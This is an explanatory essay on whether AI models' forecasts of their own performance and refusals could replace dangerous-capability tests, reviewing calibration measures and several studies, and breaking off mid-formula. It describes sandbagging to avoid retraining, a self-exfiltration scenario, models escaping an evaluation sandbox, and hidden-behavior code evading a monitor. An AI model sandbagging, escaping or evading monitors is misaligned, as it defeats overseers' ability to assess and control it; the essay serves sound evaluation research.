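# Can an AI Model's Forecasts of Its Own Behavior Replace Dangerous-Capability Tests?

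## What a self-forecast would have to do to replace a test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The models are mostly large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, and increasingly agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task in many steps. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and often while they are still training it. Some tests are inexpensive, but the most informative ones need specialists, volunteers and a lot of time. A possible shortcut is to ask the model for a self-forecast, a statement it makes before a test about how it would perform or behave in it. Whether self-forecasts could replace some tests depends on what the tests are for.

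### What the tests decide, and why the best ones are costly

Developers attach consequences to the results. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the usual form as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. He calls capability X a tripwire. (Karnofsky wrote as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, a company with such a commitment.)

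OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of these commitments in practice. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each area. A model that reaches the High threshold may not go to customers until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company judged that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get access.

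The evaluations behind such judgements vary greatly in cost. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers methods ranging from automated benchmarks to simulated attacks. With a benchmark, a developer can compare a new model's biology score with that of an older model it already considers safe. In a simulated attack, novices carry out a safe version of the attack's core steps, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate.

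Cheap and expensive tests can give different results. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 overview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed multistage bench work. Only the more expensive laboratory trial could show that help with the protocol had not turned into finished work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about later ones.

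Running a test can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Asking a model to predict its behavior is far less dangerous.

Karnofsky uses the term "limit evals" for the hardest evaluations of a capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so and use for a major decision. For biological weapons, the ideal experiment would be to tell determined people without expertise to produce and release a weapon, give some of them the model and others only textbooks and search engines, and compare the results. Since nobody can run that experiment, the limit eval is the closest safe substitute, in which the model guides an amateur through an entire harmless task of the same difficulty.

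Since even this is slow and expensive, Karnofsky also proposes cheaper tests, chosen so that failing one should be strong evidence that the model would fail the limit eval too. These tests measure prerequisites for the dangerous task. For example, a model that cannot answer questions about growing a pathogen cannot coach an amateur through growing one. A good score shows little about whether the model would pass the limit eval, so the developer moves on to a harder test.

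To replace a test, a model's statement that it cannot do a task would have to be strong evidence that it would fail. The argument from prerequisites does not establish this, because a model can be able to do a task without correctly stating that it can. Evaluators would have to measure how well the model's statements match its performance by asking it in many cases whether it can do a task, running the test whatever it answers, and comparing the two.

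### What there is to forecast

A developer can ask a model to predict whether it will succeed at a task, such as writing code that passes its checks, whether it would refuse a given harmful request, or how it would behave under pressure. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a simple set-up for refusal, in which the model predicts its response to a request and then receives the same request in a fresh context, with no memory of the prediction. To study behavior under pressure, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict, among other things, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Their practical reason for asking models for such predictions is that behavioral tests cover a small fraction of the situations a deployed model will meet, and long interactions with tools or several parties are expensive to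 build.

Task success depends mostly on a model's capabilities, while refusal and behavior under pressure depend on its propensities, or how often it does something it is able to do. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models requires providers to consider both when they search for sources of risk.

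A test score can easily mix what a model is able to do with what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with high communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. An evaluator who saw only the score could not tell reluctance from lack of skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition that separates them, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By this definition, a model's refusal to write malicious code doesn't show whether it could write it. A forecast of 0% on such a task is also ambiguous, since the model may lack the skill or may be predicting its own refusal. A dangerous-capability evaluation needs to measure the skill, because an attacker may find a way around the refusal. The forecast question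 therefore has to ask how the model would do if it tried in earnest, with specified tools and a specified amount of time.

The forecast also has to come before the attempt. An early study from Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), separated two quantities that are easy to confuse. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has already written is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it gives that it knows the answer to a question, without seeing a proposed answer. Only P(IK) resembles a self-forecast. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that in-advance confidence has been studied much less than after-the-fact confidence. After-the-fact confidence can help a person decide whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't remove the need to run a test, because the model has already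 attempted the task by then.

A reasoning model writes out hidden working before it replies, so when asked to forecast its performance on a short task, it may solve the task first and then "predict" success. This can blur the distinction between a forecast and a test. Barkan and colleagues switched off the hidden working on short coding tasks for this reason.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose a model forecasts its probability *p* of passing each of many tasks, and let *y* be 1 if it then passes and 0 if it fails.

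Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a calibrated model should succeed at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives 70%. Overconfidence is the amount by which the mean forecast *p* exceeds the mean outcome *y*. Discrimination is the model's ability to tell the tasks it will pass from those it will fail, which neither calibration nor overconfidence measures. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model passes had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen task it fails, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The Brier score, the mean of (*p* − *y*)², penalizes errors in both the level and the ordering of forecasts, and lower is better.

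Two imaginary models, with 100 tasks each, show how far these measures can come apart.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 70% on every task | 90% on 60 tasks, 80% on 40 |
| Results | passes 70, fails 30 | passes the 60, fails the 40 |
| Mean forecast | 70% | 86% |
| True success rate | 70% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 26 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.262 |

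Model A forecasts a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 70. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which tests to run, because they are the same for every task. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21. Model B forecasts 90% on the 60 tasks where it succeeds and 80% on the 40 where it fails. These forecasts rank every success above every failure, yet B's Brier score is (60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.262, worse than the 0.24 it would have scored by forecasting 60% on every task. Almost all of B's score comes from the 40 failures it forecast at 80%.

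B's forecasts are still more useful than A's if evaluators can first test B on a sample of tasks. They would see that B passes the tasks it puts at 90% and fails those it puts at 80%, and could then read its other forecasts correctly. Testing can't make A's forecasts useful in this way, because A puts every task at 70% and so doesn't rank them. Without any test results, though, a reader would take B's 80% to mean likely success at tasks that B always fails. Correcting B's forecasts therefore requires some of the testing they were meant to replace.

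### Four requirements for a substitute

The forecast success rate has to be accurate, because commitments depend on thresholds. If a developer had promised safeguards for any model that completes 75% of a set of attack tasks, Model B's forecast of 86% would trigger them even though its true rate is 60%. If the forecast were 60% and the true rate 86%, a dangerous model would go without safeguards.

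The forecasts also have to rank the tests correctly. A developer that can afford only ten of a hundred expensive tests wants to run the ten most likely to show that the model is dangerous, and it can't identify those ten from forecasts that are correct only on average.

A self-forecast also has to contain information that an outsider could not supply. Anyone can guess that a model will pass an easy exercise and fail an obscure one, and a self-forecast based on this guess can get a respectable AUROC without containing anything specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared self-forecasts with predictions made without asking the model about itself. One is the generic-agent question, which asks the same forecasting question about capable AI agents in general. Another is the cross-model mean, the average measured behavior of other models, which requires no question to the model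 at all. If a self-forecast does no better than these, it may still be a fair forecast, but the developer could have obtained one as good without asking the model about itself. To do better, a model would need privileged access, meaning information about itself that it can use and an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. This matters most when a new model differs from its predecessors, because an outsider's guess is based on the older models and dangerous-capability evaluations exist to catch those differences.

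Last, a false answer must not benefit the model or its developer. A model that lacks a skill cannot pass a hard practical test of it, but a model can easily overstate or understate its skills in a self-forecast. If answering "I can" leads to restrictions, retraining or a delayed release, a model with any aim that these would obstruct has a reason to answer "I cannot". Such deliberate understatement is a form of sandbagging. The developer also has a stake in the answer, because it loses money when a release is delayed, and it chooses how to word the question.

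### Why a wrong "I cannot" costs more than a wrong "I can"

If a model wrongly forecasts success at a dangerous task, the developer runs a test it could have skipped or installs safeguards it did not need. This can delay beneficial uses, which Karnofsky counts among the drawbacks that a tripwire has to justify, but the next test corrects the mistake. If the model wrongly forecasts failure, the developer skips the test and releases the model without the safeguards, and may learn of the mistake only when an attacker uses the model for the task.

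Overlooking a dangerous capability could cost far more than testing for it. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage. Suppose a limit eval costs $10 million and would reliably reveal such a capability, and that an overlooked capability has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss from overlooking it is $1 billion, a hundred times the cost of the test, so skipping the test saves money only if the chance that the model's "I cannot" is false is below 1%. The $10 million cost and the 1% chance of damage are invented for illustration, and a tenfold change in either would change this threshold tenfold.

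Overall accuracy hides errors of this kind. If a model can do ten of 100 dangerous tasks but predicts that it can do none, its forecasts are 90% accurate even though they miss all ten that it can do.

Real tests also tend to understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that an evaluation can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Their best example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and a procedure, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. To forecast the higher scores, the model would have had to judge both its own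 skill and what other people could build around it.

Self-forecasts could help here, since a model might report a latent skill that a clumsy test had missed. An unexpected "I can" would be a good reason to test again with better tools. But if failing a real test is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, an untested model's "I cannot" is even weaker evidence.

The European code also guards against underestimating what a model can do. According to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Appendix 3.2 of the code requires methods that minimize both under-elicitation (failing to draw out what a model can do) and deception by the model. The code's safety chapter, in the copy titled *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets a company use a simpler method than the state of the art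 only if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Asking the model is about as simple as a method can be, so under that wording its answer would have to rule out systemic risk conclusively.

### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

Researchers can easily check self-forecasts on ordinary programming exercises because a computer can grade the results. Barkan and colleagues did this, and they list tasks that evaluate dangerous capabilities as future work. Accuracy on the exercises may not carry over to those tasks.

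There is some reason to doubt that a model's self-forecasts would stay accurate on unfamiliar tasks, even harmless ones. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that models that had learned to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question, kept part of that skill on new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. When the subject changes, a model may therefore still rank questions by its chance of success better than it estimates the chances themselves. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about tests, arguing that a score of 60% on some questions from a standardized set predicts the score on the rest of the set, but that attackers do not draw their tasks from it.

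Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training may lower a model's forecasts of its performance on weapons or hacking tasks for reasons unrelated to skill. A correction based on other tasks could then make the forecast worse. Suppose a developer finds that its model's forecasts on coding tasks are 26 points too high, as Model B's are, and subtracts 26 points from every forecast. If the model understates its skill at dangerous tasks by 20 points, the corrected forecast will be 46 points too low.

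A model could plausibly overestimate itself on one subject and underestimate itself on another. Barkan and colleagues found every model they tested overconfident on coding tasks, while Blandfort and Pawar found that models understated their own harmful behavior. The second finding concerns what models tend to do, so it does not prove that they also understate dangerous abilities. But it is a reason not to assume that a model's error is the same across all subjects.

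What the model has to forecast may also differ between tests. In a coding exercise the model works alone, but a weapons evaluation often aims to measure how much more a novice achieves with the model's help than they would with a search engine. A model could judge its own code very well and still be unable to predict where a novice would go wrong in a laboratory.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, raised a broader version of this problem in a 2025 call for research proposals, asking how reliably simple, cheap measures predict complex capabilities and whether the relationship changes with the model's size and design. For self-forecasts, the direct way to find out is to run many of the dangerous-capability tests that the forecasts were meant to replace, and to repeat some of them whenever the model changes.

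## Forecasting success on coding and agent tasks

The early forecasts in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) concerned questions that a model answers in a single reply. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends P(IK), the probability "that I know", to agents as P(IS), the probability "that I succeed". An agent's success depends on a long series of file edits, commands and test runs, so to estimate P(IS) a model has to anticipate obstacles that it will meet partway through the work, as well as judge what it knows.

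### Forecasts on single coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on forecasts of success. The first used the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, each of which describes a Python function for the model to write. The researchers showed the model a task, told it not to solve it, and warned that failing after a forecast of success would be a "very costly mistake". The model had to reply with only its percentage chance of solving the task in one attempt. Separately, the researchers had the same model attempt the task and tested the code it wrote.

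Every model tested, across Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, overestimated how many exercises it would pass. Most still did better than chance at predicting which exercises they would pass.

The researchers had expected newer and more capable models to forecast better. They ranked the models in each family by their average score on four coding and knowledge benchmarks. In the Claude family, each higher-ranked model was less overconfident than the one below it, and discrimination appeared to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

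A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will forecast better, and would have to measure forecast accuracy again at each release. The Claude trend might continue, but it is based on a handful of models from one company, the newest from 2025.

Weak discrimination may also have more to do with the exercises than with the models. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a companion post with earlier results from the same project, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out that easy and hard exercises in BigCodeBench may look alike, in which case a human programmer would struggle to rank them too. They had no human results for comparison. Their later paper cites other researchers' findings that, on trivia questions and hand-drawn illustrations, models were about as good as people, or better, at telling which answers they would get right. Whatever the explanation, weak discrimination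 makes it hard for a developer to use the forecasts to choose which tests to skip.

### Why the models had to answer without reasoning

Barkan and colleagues set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero so that the models could not solve an exercise before forecasting. If a model can solve a task while forecasting, the test costs about as much as the forecast, and only the test gives a result that the developer can check. Self-forecasts could save money only where doing the task is much more expensive than thinking about it, as with laboratory work or a computer intrusion that takes days.

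With reasoning switched off, the experiment measured the models in a weaker state than the one that matters for a safety decision, because people mostly use such models with reasoning on. It also did not test whether a model could forecast better by reasoning about a task's difficulty without solving it.

One remedy is to choose tasks that a model cannot finish in its hidden reasoning, as Barkan and colleagues did in their third experiment. Kaddour and colleagues added a restriction by giving the forecasting agent read-only access to a software project. The agent could search and read the project's files and history but could not change or run anything, so it could still draft a repair in its reasoning but could not test it.

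### What correcting for overconfidence achieves

A developer with some test results could correct for overconfidence by treating a 90% forecast as, say, 60%. The companion post by Barkan and colleagues turns forecasts into bets to show how much such a correction helps.

Suppose a client offers a model a series of contracts. Each contract pays *r* if the model solves a coding exercise and costs it *c* if it fails, and the model accepts whenever its forecast is above some cut-off. Let *f* be the share of exercises that the model can solve. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of solvable exercises that it accepts, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unsolvable exercises that it accepts. The expected profit per contract offered is

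*r* × *f* × TPR − *c* × (1 − *f*) × FPR.

If a success pays $1, a failure costs $1 and the model can solve half of the exercises, the average profit per contract offered is (TPR − FPR) / 2. A model with perfect self-knowledge would accept exactly the contracts it could fulfil and earn an average of $0.50. A model that accepted everything or chose at random would earn an average of zero.

At these stakes, a model that acts on its own forecasts should accept any contract it gives more than a 50% chance of success. GPT-4.1 forecast above 50% on every exercise, so under this rule it accepted every contract, failed on half of them and earned nothing. A developer who took forecasts below 50% to mean "I cannot" and skipped those tests would have skipped none.

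The researchers then used the actual results to find GPT-4.1's most profitable cut-off, 0.97, which raised its average profit to about $0.10. By the formula, the model now accepted solvable exercises at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than unsolvable ones, as it would if it accepted 60% of the exercises it could solve and 40% of those it could not. The new cut-off removes the effect of overconfidence, so the remaining $0.40 shortfall is due to poor discrimination. The $0.10 may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same results to choose the cut-off and to score it.

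The correction helps only when a model can solve a moderate share of the exercises. If it can solve one in ten, accepting contracts is profitable only if the model accepts solvable exercises at more than nine times the rate of unsolvable ones, because unsolvable ones are nine times as common. When the solvable share was low or high, the models did no better than chance even with the best cut-off.

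Dangerous-capability tests often cover skills that a model has only begun to acquire, so the model can solve only a small share of the tasks. Overlooking a dangerous skill is also far worse than running an unneeded test. This difference would shift the best cut-off so that the developer ran more tests, but it would not make the forecasts more informative.

The post also roughly estimates how reliable a model's most confident forecasts are. In its scenario, an AI tries to copy itself out of its developer's control and acts only when it has maximum confidence that it can exploit a weakness. BigCodeBench exercises stand in for the weaknesses. The researchers set the difficulty so that an AI choosing at random would escape 5% of the time, and many models escaped roughly twice as often. By the post's formula, a rise from 5% to 10% means that the model was about twice as likely to give its top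 forecast to an exercise it passed as to one it failed. The figure is imprecise because most models gave their top forecast to only 50 to 100 exercises.

### Learning from failed contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues let the models choose which contracts to accept. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts, earning $1 for each correct solution and losing $1 for each wrong one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. The model could still see all of this when the next contract arrived, and Barkan and colleagues instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

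The researchers built the sequences from 271 exercises that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. Nine contracts allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns of solvable and unsolvable exercises, and the researchers used each pattern once. Half of the contracts at every position were therefore solvable, and a run of failures gave no hint about whether the next exercise was solvable. The main thing a model could learn from its record was that it was failing about half the time and should lower its forecasts.

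No model fully learned this, and at the ninth contract every model's average forecast was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, as a perfect forecaster would, and its profit rose as a result. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

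These profits came mostly from greater caution. AUROC rose only slightly in the models that gained most, and it did not improve in Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances far more than its forecasts, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. Suppose a model accepts only contracts it gives more than an 85% chance of success, and most of its forecasts are just above that threshold. Lowering them all by a few points will make it decline many contracts. It would have failed those contracts more often than the ones it still accepts, because its forecasts already ranked the exercises a little better than chance.

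The researchers estimated risk aversion from the models' choices. For each level of winnings *w*, they found the forecast *p* at which a model switched from declining to accepting. At that point a rational model is indifferent between taking the bet and keeping what it has, so

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u* is the value the model places on its winnings. A model that switches at 50% gives a lost dollar the same weight as a gained one. A model that switches at 80% behaves as if a loss weighed four times as much as a gain. Every model was risk-averse at every level of winnings, and the switching points correctly predicted nearly all of the models' decisions.

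Barkan and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the models report their confidence reliably. The evidence is weak, because each model wrote its percentage and then its decision in the same reply. A model that has just written 90% is likely to accept, whatever the 90% was based on.

The choice of exercises also limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. Every model in the original group passed the 271 exercises and failed the 193, so an outsider with any one model's results could have predicted all the others' without asking the models anything. High profits would therefore not be evidence of privileged access. The other 676 exercises, which only some models solved, would be better for detecting it.

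### Forecasts that change during a task

For longer work, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported bug in an existing software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file. It estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting the fix. The researchers ran ten set-ups, five with OpenAI models and five with Claude models, and switched reasoning on in four of them. Only the first estimate, made after a single tool call, is close to a self-forecast, because the later ones draw on more and more of the attempt itself.

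All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. In four of the ten set-ups (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), the estimate made after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than the first estimate. The set-ups with reasoning did no better than the others, and some did worse.

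The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which helped to distinguish those tasks from the rest. It rose more slowly on the tasks they would fail, but kept rising until it was again similar for both groups. A developer who waited for a late estimate would have let most of the run finish and received a worse forecast than an early one. Discrimination recovered for several of the Sonnet models when they were asked to reflect on the finished repair, but by then the developer could run the tests.

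Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which a typical repair changes about 107 lines of code across four files. When a run was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, they asked an agent built on the same model to estimate its chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. Estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro also fell. The drop was nearly the same in successful and failed runs, though Claude's was slightly larger in successful ones.

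The two studies used different models, tasks of different difficulty, and different prompts. Barkan and colleagues told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task, and asked for an estimate after every call. Kaddour and colleagues asked them to assess progress and mentioned signs of confusion to look for. Any of these differences could explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. Until someone tests these differences separately, a developer can't treat a falling estimate as a sign that a run is failing.

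An agent's confidence during a run can also look more informative than it is, because the length of a run can itself predict the result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests agents on ALFWorld, a simulated household where they do chores through text commands and where successful and failed attempts differ systematically in length. The confidence of a small model without training in forecasting separated successful from failed attempts at the same chore with an AUROC of about 0.65. A baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Barkan and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem because they compare estimates from the same step of each task, although an agent that finishes early keeps its last estimate for the remaining steps.

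### Newer agents and harder tasks

Kaddour and colleagues also collected forecasts made before the run, the only kind that could replace a test. The agent read the task description and explored the project without running anything, then estimated its probability of success. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the Brier score a forecaster would get by predicting the model's actual success rate for every task.

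| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All three agents did worse than the constant forecast. Gemini put the chance of success close to 100% for nearly every task, so its forecasts barely distinguished between tasks. GPT and Claude appeared to rank the tasks somewhat better than chance, but with only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. A larger sample might show that their forecasts are useful for telling successes from failures, or that they can barely do so.

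In all three models, an agent that reviewed the finished repair was slightly worse at telling successes from failures than one that had only seen the task, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the agent from how difficult the task is. In one example, an agent put its chances at 45% because it was unsure of the exact setting a web browser component required. The reviewing agent saw tidy code and raised the estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

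The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all the methods in the study, including the reviews of finished repairs, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while 11% of the estimates on passed tasks gave a chance below 30%. The 11% matters more to a developer deciding which tests to skip, because each of those estimates is close to an "I cannot" about a task the agent completed.

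*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) collected forecasts on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure systems, repair software or process data. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and a further-trained version of it, Tmax-9B. Each model saw only a task's description and gave its probability of solving the task. Separately, each model attempted every task 32 times. The table gives the results for TBLite, the easier of two benchmarks, which has 100 tasks. The mean forecasts are approximate and were calculated by adding the reported gaps to the success rates.

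| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| Success rate on a single attempt | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Gap | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts | 92% | 84% | 85% |

On the second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 mostly harder tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All the models lowered their forecasts there, but their actual success rates fell by more.

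GLM-5.2's forecasts look much better than those of the small models, but part of the difference comes from its higher success rate. GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time on TBLite, so it could be overconfident by at most 27 points, and it was overconfident by about half that much. Tmax-9B was also overconfident by about half of its maximum, which was 45 points. GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 on TBLite, against 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. Forecasting 73% for every task would have scored 0.20 or better, so even the best forecaster in the study did not beat a constant forecast at its own success rate. A developer would have to measure the success rate before using that constant forecast.

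Two of the tasks show how mixed the forecasts were. On one, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. On the other, both models forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Qwen's forecast was close to GLM-5.2's success rate, as one would expect if Qwen was judging how hard the task looked for a capable agent rather than its own chances. A single example can't establish this, but it shows why researchers need to compare self-forecasts with answers to the generic-agent question.

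Whether a forecast is overconfident also depends on how many attempts the model gets. All three models forecast too high a success rate for a single attempt on TBLite, but their mean forecasts were below the share of tasks that they solved at least once in 32 attempts. The same forecasts would therefore understate what a model makes possible for an attacker who can check whether an exploit worked and keep trying until it does. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B's mean forecast was also below the share of tasks that it solved within 32 attempts, but Qwen3.5-9B's mean forecast of about 63% was above its share of 56%. A forecast question for a safety test therefore has to state the number of attempts, and the developer can't assume that a model's overconfidence will make up for leaving this out.

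### Ratings of skill at a whole type of task

Safety thresholds usually apply to types of task. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets capability levels for cybersecurity as a whole, so a developer might want to ask a model for one rating of its cybersecurity skill instead of hundreds of separate forecasts.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested such ratings on predictions from tables of data. In one task, a model used a person's other survey answers to predict whether they had diabetes. The researchers described each dataset and outcome to four models and asked each model to rate how well it would do, on a scale of 1 to 5 and on a scale of 0 to 1. They also asked it to forecast its own AUROC, which here measures how well its predictions separate people with the outcome from people without it. They then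 compared the answers with the models' actual performance on 31 datasets.

The models' self-ratings had some relation to performance for GPT-4o, but little or none for the three smaller models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A better predictor was how widely a model's predictions varied when it did the tasks, which can be measured without checking whether the predictions were right. Models that did badly on a dataset often gave nearly the same probability to every person in it. The spread of the predictions accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance between datasets, and for 27% of Llama's.

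Performance also varied widely within each dataset. The researchers had the models predict other columns of the same tables, such as a person's age group instead of their income. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in scores across these tasks, and the rest was between tasks from the same dataset. When the researchers adjusted for some outcomes being harder to predict by any method, the share explained by datasets rose to 53%, which still left nearly half of the variation within datasets.

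If dangerous skills vary as much within a field, a single rating could be right on average and still mislead. A model that rated itself weak at cybersecurity might be weak at most of it but very good at the one technique an attacker needs. Predicting columns of survey data is very different from breaking into computers, though, and the four models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o was the strongest of the four and had the most informative ratings, so later models may rate themselves better. But Barkan and colleagues found no trend among GPT and Llama models in their first experiment, which is a reason to check whether later models do improve before relying on it.

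### From coding tests to dangerous-capability tests

None of these studies set out to score self-forecasts on tests of hacking or biological-weapons skills. The closest Barkan and colleagues come is proposing to use tests in which a model tries to write code with hidden behavior that a monitor will not notice. The model has to forecast both whether its code will work and whether the monitor will miss the hidden behavior. BigCodeBench exercises require only the first forecast. The companion post's escape scenario also lacks the second, as the post acknowledges.

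Such measurements would be useful even to a developer who doesn't intend to skip tests, because accurate self-forecasts could make a model more dangerous. In a cyberattack, a failed step can alert the defender, so an agent that attempts only the steps it can complete is harder to catch. Overconfidence currently makes agents more likely to attempt steps that fail. According to the companion post, it would also cause a model that deliberately aimed for a lower test score to score well below its target, which would make the attempt easier to detect. A developer who trained a model to forecast more accurately to save on testing would weaken both protections.

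## Forecasting refusals of harmful requests

Models appear to forecast their refusals much better than their success at coding. In the single-author preprint *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Tanay Gondil of Purdue University asked four models whether they would refuse various requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time. The published figures are detailed enough to check how much of that accuracy comes from the model's knowledge of itself.

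### The experiment

Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten topics, including weapons, drugs, hacking, fraud and hate speech. Each topic had five safe educational questions, five edgy but harmless questions, and ten borderline, five likely harmful and five clearly harmful requests. The clearly harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection. Two paraphrases of each request brought the total to 900 versions. Llama 3.1 405B received some extra ones.

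The model predicted whether it would refuse each version and rated both its confidence and the harmfulness of the request from 1 to 5. An automated classifier labeled its actual response, given in a fresh context, as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The main analysis counts partial refusals as refusals.

### Sensitivity and bias

A model can wrongly predict that it will refuse or wrongly predict that it will answer, and accuracy does not distinguish these errors. Gondil separates them with signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. The hit rate *H* is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of answered requests for which it had predicted a refusal. Two quantities follow from these rates:

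*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

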